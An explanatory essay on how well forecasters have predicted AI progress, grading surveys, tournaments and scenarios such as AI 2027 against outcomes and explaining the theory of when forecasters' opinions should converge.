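*The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes between what to expect *if we learn* that something has happened and what would happen *if we made it so*. A conditional score can only measure accuracy on the first question. The forecaster who says 29% has answered that question correctly, but people who want to know how fast AI would progress without regulation usually mean the second, and nobody can observe its answer once governments have intervened.

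Forecasters can avoid voided scores by also publishing an unconditional date, which allows for slowdowns and anything else that might delay the milestone. They can also give a separate probability of a slowdown, so that readers can tell whether a late date comes from doubts about the technology or from an expectation that regulators will slow it down.

### Judging the reasoning instead

The alternative to scoring is to judge whether a forecaster's model has plausible assumptions and whether its conclusion follows from them. This doesn't require waiting for the outcome. It can also distinguish forecasters who reach the same number for opposite reasons, which a score cannot do. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb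 if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. Both arrive at 18%, so both get the same score when North Korea tests a weapon in 2006.

However, the forecasters' reasons can also be scored. The second forecaster gave the regime a 90% chance of surviving, while the first gave it 20%, and it survived. It then built the bomb, which the first had given a 90% chance if the regime survived and the second had given 20%. If AI forecasters split their dates into steps like these, many of the steps would resolve years before the milestone. Readers would then learn which assumptions had failed as well as whose date was wrong.

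Some flaws in reasoning are visible before any forecast resolves. If an event has a constant risk and a 20% chance of happening within five years, its chance is 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who started at 10% or more mostly raised their forecasts for later dates too little, and that the nuclear experts, who were the most accurate, came closest to the constant-risk formula. Someone forecasting AI may have good reasons to expect the risk to change over time, but they ought to be able to state them.

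But judging reasoning is much less reliable when nothing checks the judges. Sarma and colleagues themselves report the criticism that models based on the brain's computing power may do little to persuade readers who start with different beliefs about the inputs. A reader who "evaluates the assumptions" of such a model may only be measuring how well it agrees with her. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that AI forecasting may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. If so, experts will disagree about whose reasoning is best for the same reasons they disagree about dates.

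Unscored judgment also has a poor record. Nobody systematically tracked early predictions about AI, and in Armstrong and Sotala's analysis, experts' predicted dates looked no different from non-experts'. Tetlock and colleagues say both sides in the debate over long-range forecasting can explain away almost any result. Skeptics can dismiss a success as a fluke, and optimists can blame a failure on the choice of forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on questions that would change their minds, which would again require scoring forecasts.

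RAND's recommendations also require scoring. Somebody has to rule on whether AI has automated more than half of AI research before an agency can act on that trigger, and the ruling will be at least as contentious as the one on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Sarma and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, which is scoring. They rate some evidence, including trends in computing power and investment, as more robust than specific dates, but their ratings concern how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts AGI.

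Even incomplete scores can count heavily against extreme forecasts. Suppose that in 2020 one person gave AI a 95% chance of being able to do all remote work by the end of 2025, and another gave it 10%. AI could not do so by then, so the second person had given the actual outcome 18 times as much probability as the first (90% against 5%). Confident skeptics can score just as badly. If we accept the tally, AI reached the SAT threshold by the same date, and someone who gave that a 2% chance trails someone who gave it 50% by 25 to 1. Neither result depends on when AGI arrives or on whether people agree that it has.

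The skeptics have a stronger case about forecasts that differ only in the distant future. If one forecaster's median is 2045 and another's is 2060, but they agree about the next ten years, both will get the same scores for that decade. Anyone choosing between those dates today therefore has to rely on the arguments for them.

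## How forecasters have done on AI questions with known answers

People have graded a few hundred forecasts about AI, nearly all less than six years ahead. Most groups underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. The forecasters who predicted the fastest progress aren't necessarily the best, because anyone who tends to predict fast progress looks skilled when progress is fast. A record is more convincing if the forecasters also correctly predicted what would go slowly.

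### Early records, 2016 to 2023

The oldest of these records comes from the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey. Machine learning researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty song. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, scored the probabilities that the median answers implied for five and a half years after the survey. By his count, AI could do ten of the tasks by then, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Someone who knew that AI would manage ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have given each task a 31% chance and scored 0.21.

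Levermore also tested how the experts would have scored with different dates. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, their score would have worsened to about 0.26 or 0.27. When he shuffled their dates among the tasks, it worsened to 0.31. The shuffle matters most because it keeps the overall pace the same and removes only the experts' knowledge of which tasks would come first. They evidently had some idea of the order, although Levermore tried only one shuffle. AI moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

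The grading was rough because the survey asked when a leading lab *could* do a task within a year if it tried, while Levermore counted only tasks that someone had publicly done. He thought the true count could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He also rounded forecasts down, so a task with a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten counted as 10%.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, ran a more precise test. In August and September 2021, he recruited professional forecasters through the website Hypermind to give probability distributions for AI's best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

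Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters had expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and AI reached about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognizing actions in videos, but somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it. Forecasters who expected faster progress on every benchmark would have missed that last result by more.

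The size of the MATH error depended a lot on luck. A model called Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. However, Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and even its distribution for 2026 put only about a 25% chance on scores above 50.3%.

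Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt had published his forecasts in July 2022, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he compared them with the outcomes. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters. Sarma and colleagues say the contests show that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, which is true of the first year but less so of the second.

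Steinhardt also ranked the participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. They had forecast benchmark scores for 2024, which was still a year away, so he compared their forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, so he ranked the experts higher. In effect, he used intersubjective scoring, with a better-informed crowd's forecasts in place of the outcome.

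In 2023, Metaculus graded its own record on AI. It used 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about a number or date, on subjects from benchmarks to export bans.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

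Lower is better in both columns. The know-nothing forecast gives 50% on every yes-or-no question and spreads probability evenly over the allowed range on the others, so it isn't hard to beat. According to Metaculus, perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time, so there are too few questions to rule out good calibration.

The middle row shows that weighting people by their past accuracy improved the yes-or-no forecasts but slightly worsened the others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the Metaculus Prediction also pushes probabilities toward the extremes, which worsens scores when the crowd is already overconfident.

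### The XPT's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes the results. These are the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to four AI outcomes that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
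|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, as Steinhardt's provisional ranking had suggested. The Olympiad question could have exaggerated this, because it would still have been open in 2025 if AI had not succeeded. Leaving it out makes little difference, raising the averages to 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the other group.

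The experts' advantage is hard to measure because the outcomes are closely related. On a typical question, the experts gave the actual outcome 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the evidence is probably much nearer 2.8 to 1.

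The climate questions give a reason to doubt that the experts forecast AI better simply because they knew more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate experts were different people, but this pattern is what we would see if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to progress fast enough to match that optimism.

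Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

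The researchers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views on the distant future to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant. Counting only the most accurate participants would therefore leave roughly the same range of views on risk.

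That result is weaker than it may look because it rests on only 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI. With so few questions, luck would shrink any real correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range views. The result gives no reason to choose among long-range views by short-range accuracy, but a better measure of accuracy might still be useful.

### A survey about 2025

For its survey, AI Digest asked 421 people around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. All the questions had the same deadline, so the results aren't biased toward events that happened early. Epoch AI compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

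| Question | Value shown at first | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
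| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The RE-Bench forecast was one of the almost exact ones, but its accuracy is uncertain because the outcome comes from testing one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Another model might have scored higher. Some people guessed too low on Cybench partly because they wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

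The largest error was in forecasting revenue, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated revenue figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion from that starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no answer. The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same score as forecasting 50% every time. On weapons, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats. But OpenAI's definition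 also covered giving beginners meaningful help with known threats, which is how its models reached the higher rating.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. The group that expected it later did slightly better, though not significantly.

The benchmark results help explain the tie. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10.1 points. Adding ten points to each median would have reduced the average miss only to 9.8, because the improvements on Cybench and OSWorld would have been nearly canceled by larger misses on the other two. Subtracting ten points would have raised it to 16.6. The people with later dates probably went less than ten points below the medians, or made up for it on other questions.

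The survey also had few respondents with long timelines. Half expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The tie is therefore weak evidence about forecasters like Erdil, whose median for automating remote work was around 2045.

A forecaster could also rank well on eleven questions despite making large errors. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra came third out of 421 but had predicted revenue of only $17 billion.

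### What AI had already overtaken by October 2026

One early result from LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters that began in 2025, concerns the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI's best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

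As a reader pointed out under that post, though, the benchmark had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models before it had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, which makes the jump look less dramatic.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded forecasts by the LEAP panel, company leaders and himself against about 18 months of progress. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August.

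| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
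| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts underestimated it less. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were far too low. His forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 may instead prove too high.

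AI solved a major open problem in mathematics sooner than almost everyone expected. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies only about a 4% chance of a solution that soon. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. The same survey series had scored a respectable 0.19 for its 2016 forecasts, so anyone who relied on that record would have been badly misled about mathematics.

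Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most of the others correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 aren't due until the end of the year, but one has clearly failed. She was about 80% confident that AI still wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December, and the first two alone had nearly reached that by July.

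### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd thinks company leaders were the only group that mostly erred towards optimism, and only slightly. He says that when they predicted something within six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

That rule is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as six. It also doesn't specify how to correct a longer forecast. If leaders are late by at most a year, however long the forecast, something they expect in two years could take three. If events take up to three times as long as leaders expect, it could take six years. Todd's 18 months of evidence can't show which correction is right, and the difference matters when interpreting a leader's date for AGI.

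AI leaders have done worse at predicting AI's effects than its abilities. Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company was "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about the social and economic consequences. The economist David Autor suggests that leaders may have noticed the job market changing more slowly than they expected, and may also have realized that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business. Their public statements may therefore never have been honest forecasts.

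Forecasters did much worse on a different selection of claims. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, tracks public predictions selected as the loudest. Of the first five to be settled, it marks one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five claims chosen for being loud are a poor sample of anyone's forecasts, but Todd's selection of mostly benchmarks and revenue isn't neutral either.

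AI 2027 is the most closely watched prediction of fast progress. It describes one detailed future without attaching probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier or log score. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, instead estimates the pace of real progress compared with the scenario's. At a pace of 50%, for example, events would take twice as long as the scenario says.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produced 58–66%, while treating all 15 predictions separately produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which it treats as less informative than AI's abilities. That is a reasonable view, but the choice of averaging method noticeably changes the implied timeline. An event two years into the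 scenario would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

The group's estimate had risen to 70–90% by August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it projected the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario's qualitative predictions are harder to grade. The scenario said that AIs would function more like employees in 2025, and the group judged that description "fairly accurate". AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's similar claim, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a failure. Either verdict is defensible, because software developers were using agents heavily by then and most other workers weren't.

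AI may also be progressing more slowly on everyday work than on benchmarks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks with answers a computer can check, whereas real work is messy. The evidence covers only a few months, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. But if Naam is right, the figure of 70–90% overstates how quickly AI is approaching the scenario's later stages.

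The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities for the predictions, we can't tell whether that is a good record. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had seemed 20% likely beforehand, but poor if each had seemed 80% likely.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. Three of its eight major predictions are on track and one, that openly available models would fade, is clearly wrong. The other four are still unsettled.

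### Why the errors mostly point the same way

Forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, even on questions with deadlines fixed in advance. But the evidence is weaker than the number of low forecasts suggests, because many of them came from the same mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, and this one misjudgment made his forecasts too low across benchmarks.

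He also made the mistake of expecting benchmark scores to rise by the same number of points each year, which will matter even if the pace of progress changes. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who assume equal yearly gains will be too low for most of the climb, though they may be too high near the top. Something like that overestimate happened with SWE-Bench Verified in 2025, when many people expected the score to keep climbing to about 90%.

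Early grading also favors people who predicted fast progress, because a benchmark's record score can rise but never fall. Suppose a panel gives its median forecast for 2030 on each of 20 benchmarks, and AI eventually finishes above ten of the medians and below the other ten. By the end of 2026, AI might already have passed three of them. Anyone who graded only the settled questions would find three forecasts that were too low and none that were too high, because the ten that are too high can't be identified until 2030. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2030 and Todd's FrontierMath forecast are both early results of this kind.

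A few of the records show skill that a general belief in fast or slow progress couldn't have produced. In Levermore's grading, the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were close in their forecasts for 2023 on both benchmarks, and neither erred in the same direction on both. But the first result describes the median of a survey, so it doesn't show which researchers to trust, and the second rests on two questions about a single year.

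None of the records shows that particular people are skilled at long-range AI forecasting, because nobody has enough graded long-range forecasts. The XPT comes closest, but accuracy in it was unrelated to views on distant risks. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the people who do well, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to turn such a record into weights for long-range forecasts.

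In an influential 2020 model, Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how soon companies could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she correctly predicted the growth in computing power and the AI boom that followed, but that her date was about twenty years too late. According to a passage from the essay that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, her main error was assuming that better algorithms would make computers 30% more effective each year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

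A forecaster can therefore be right about most of the trends behind a date and still get the date badly wrong. This verdict on Cotra's date is provisional, though. AGI had not arrived when the essay came out, so its author could only compare her date with what people in 2026 expected.

The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the people who were accurate by 2025 are still accurate then. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times as much as the experts did.

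## What agreement near a deadline does and does not show

However far apart their forecasts were in 2022, the XPT's superforecasters and experts will almost certainly agree by the last week of 2030 about whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, because they will be able to look it up. Forecasts often converge as a question nears its deadline, but this does not by itself show that the forecasters have learned from the evidence or from one another, because some convergence happens even if nobody learns anything.

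*Dispersion* is the spread of forecasts across people at one time. A fall in dispersion is evidence of *convergence* only if it is larger than the fall that an approaching deadline or a change of scale would produce anyway.

### Fixed deadlines and open dates

The question "Will the milestone arrive by the end of 2030?" has a fixed deadline, unlike "When will it arrive?" In the table below, Ines and Tom keep their curves from the end of 2026 and afterwards learn only that the milestone hasn't arrived.

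| At the end of | Ines: chance by the end of 2030 | Tom: chance by the end of 2030 | Ines's median | Tom's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 6% | 2030 | 2050 |
| 2028 | 33% | 3% | 2033 | 2052 |
| 2029 | 20% | 1.6% | 2034 | 2053 |
| 2030 | 0% | 0% | 2035 | 2053 |

The gap between the forecasters' probabilities for the fixed deadline falls from 44 percentage points to zero, but the gap between their estimated arrival dates falls only from 20 years to 18. If the milestone had arrived in 2029, they would also have agreed on the fixed-deadline question, at 100%.

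Anyone who follows the news will end up near 0% or 100% as the deadline approaches, because not much can happen in the time that remains. With a month to go, someone who thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in any given year should give it 5.6%, and someone who thinks it has a 3% chance should give it 0.25%. Their forecasts are only about five points apart, although one annual estimate is about 17 times the other. People who still disagree widely by then probably disagree about how the question will be judged.

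Disagreement that is hard to see in percentages is easier to see in odds. At the end of 2026, Ines puts the odds of arrival by 2030 at even and Tom puts them at 6 to 94, so her odds are about 16 times his. The ratio is still about 16 at the end of 2028 and at the end of 2029.

So late agreement on a fixed deadline proves nothing. But if twenty forecasters in 2026 all gave arrival by the end of 2030 a probability between 40% and 45%, the approaching deadline couldn't explain their agreement, since Ines and Tom are 44 points apart on the same day. The twenty might have strong evidence, or they might have read the same report or copied one another, and it would take other tests to find out. They could also all be wrong, like the two pandemic teams that agreed closely on policies while underestimating deaths.

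If a question has no deadline, forecasters may never agree. A and B, with their constant hazards of 30% and 3%, would disagree as much after fifty years without the event as they did at the start.

### Gaps in years shrink as the dates get closer

Suppose that in 2020 two forecasters had medians of 2030 and 2060, and that in 2026 they have medians of 2028 and 2034. The second forecaster expected to wait four times as long as the first in 2020 (40 years against 10), and still does in 2026 (eight years against two). This can look like dramatic convergence because the gap between their medians has fallen from 30 years to six. The last four rows of this table assume that each forecaster's hazard for the milestone stays constant from year to year.

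| | In 2020 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until each median | 10 and 40 | 2 and 8 |
| Gap in years | 30 | 6 |
| Ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Gap in log time remaining | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Overlap of the two curves | 53% | 53% |
| Gap in the chance of arrival by 2028 | 30 points | 34 points |
| Gap in the chance of arrival by 2035 | 42 points | 41 points |
| Gap in the chance of arrival by 2050 | 47 points | 12 points |

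Log time remaining is the natural logarithm of the number of years until a forecaster's median. The difference between two forecasters' logarithms depends only on the ratio of their remaining times, so it stays at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 as long as one has four times as many years left as the other. This is the easiest measure to use, because most forecasters publish a median. It is unreliable when the dates are very close, since in December 2026 a median of "2027" could mean a few weeks away or a year away. It also can't be calculated for people who think the milestone will never arrive or already has.

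The overlap is the share of probability that two forecasters place on the same dates. It equals one minus the *total variation distance*, which is also the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. QuantEcon's economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* defines this distance as 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts with nothing in common. Here it is 47 points in both years, but the largest disagreement was about arrival by roughly 2046 in the 2020 forecasts and by roughly 2031 in the 2026 forecasts. Calculating the overlap requires each forecaster's whole probability curve, which few people publish.

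The chance of arrival by a fixed date is the most useful measure for decisions, but whether forecasters have converged on it depends on the date. The two forecasters here disagree slightly more about 2028 than they did before, and far less about 2050. Someone planning for 2050 can reasonably say they have converged, because both now think the milestone will probably have arrived by then. It is best to report the chance for several dates, all far enough in the future to keep the deadline effect small.

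The passing of time alone changes all of these measures at least slightly. If Ines and Tom keep their original curves and the milestone hasn't been reached by the end of 2030, the ratio of their remaining waits falls from 6 to 4.6 and their overlap rises from 40% to 50%. A fair test would take everyone's old curves, remove the years that have passed, rescale what is left and compare the result with everyone's new curves. If Ines and Tom published new forecasts with a 70% overlap, only the rise from 50% to 70% would need an explanation.

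### Why theorists expect people to agree

Some economists think that rational people who know one another's opinions should end up agreeing. The idea comes from a theorem about two people with the same *prior*, meaning the probabilities they would hold before either received any private information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

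The proof starts with all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. In each one, the first person's private information leads her to the same probability, q₁, so q₁ is also the average probability of the event over all of them. The second person's probability, q₂, is also the average, for the same reason. Both averages use the same prior over the same situations, so q₁ = q₂.

In Aumann's example, two people want to know how likely a coin of unknown bias is to land heads. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails. If they both started by thinking every bias equally likely, the first gives heads a 2/3 chance and the second gives it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

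If neither person knows how often the other tossed the coin, neither knows how much weight to give the other's forecast. A forecast of 2/3 could come from a single head, or from three heads and a tail. Readers of AI forecasts have the same difficulty, because a median of 2030 could rest on a weekend's reading or on years of work.

Knowing each other's numbers is not enough to guarantee agreement. Aumann gives a counterexample with four equally likely cases, which can be represented by cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card at random and asks Lena and Omar for the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Lena is told only whether the card is one of the lower pair (1 and 2) or the upper pair (3 and 4). Omar is told only whether it is the 4.

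The card is the 1. Lena knows it is the 1 or the 2, so she gives 50%. Omar knows it isn't the 4, so he gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's number from the rules, yet they disagree. The numbers are not common knowledge, because Omar thinks the card could be the 3, in which case Lena wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 100%.

When they talk, Lena first says 50%. Omar learns nothing from this, because she would have said it whatever the card was. He says 1/3, and Lena says 50% again. If the card had been the 3, she would have used Omar's 1/3 to rule out the 4, and said 0%. So Omar rules out the 3 and moves to 50%.

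Econlib (2015), an economics website, quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson as writing that knowing someone's opinion is enough to eliminate differences due to information. The card example shows that this summary is too loose. Omar knew Lena's opinion from the start but learned something from it only when she repeated it after hearing his.

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate their 1982 theorem that two people who take turns stating their probabilities always end up agreeing. This holds when they have a common prior, the number of possible situations is finite, and each person draws every conclusion that follows from what they hear.

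Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two rational people repeat the same two conflicting numbers for any chosen number of rounds of conversation, then suddenly agree. Early agreement may not last either. In another of their examples, both people say 25% twice, then both move to 75%. They prove that any finite exchange could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone claims to be certain and the other person doesn't immediately agree. So an outsider can't tell from a few years of published AI dates alone whether the forecasters are being irrational.

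AI forecasters probably don't have a common prior. Aumann says that people who respect each other and still disagree might be evidence against this assumption, though he adds that they may suspect each other of bias. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data, which also counts against it. If Ines and Tom differ in their basic assumptions about how technology develops, neither has to change their mind on hearing the other's date. They may also be forecasting slightly different milestones, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. A group that updates its forecast quarterly gets four rounds of conversation a year, and new models come out in between.

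### Different priors, shared evidence

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that doesn't require a common prior. If two people start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of evidence, their probabilities for everything still to come *merge* over time, meaning that the total variation distance between them shrinks to zero. The two people must agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. They can disagree greatly about how likely an event is, but neither may assign zero probability to anything the other thinks could happen.

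Forecasters can easily break this condition. B, with a constant 3% hazard, is certain that the milestone will arrive eventually. Suppose another forecaster, N, agrees with B except for a 10% chance that it will never arrive. After a hundred years without the milestone, N will give "never" a 70% chance, while B will still give the milestone a 3% chance of arriving in the next year. B can't move toward N's view because B gave "never" a probability of zero at the start, and evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

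Even if the condition holds, the theorem may guarantee very little about a single milestone. A and B satisfy the condition, since both give some probability to every year and none to "never". Their opinions will therefore merge, but only on the day the milestone arrives, when both can see that it has. Until then, their curves for the remaining wait will still overlap by 27%, however many years pass without the milestone.

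People who are unsure about the hazard can learn from waiting. Suppose Lena gives a 90% chance that A's hazard is right and a 10% chance that B's is, while Omar gives the reverse. At first, Lena puts the chance of reaching the milestone in the coming year at 27%, and Omar puts it at 6%. After ten years without the milestone, their estimates for the next year are 10% and 3%, and after twenty they are 3.4% and 3.0%. They take about two decades to agree, which is too late for most decisions that depended on their agreement.

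Beliefs can merge slowly even with plentiful evidence. QuantEcon simulates two people who see the same tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but the distance between their beliefs about the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. That distance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.05 would take about 14,000 tosses.

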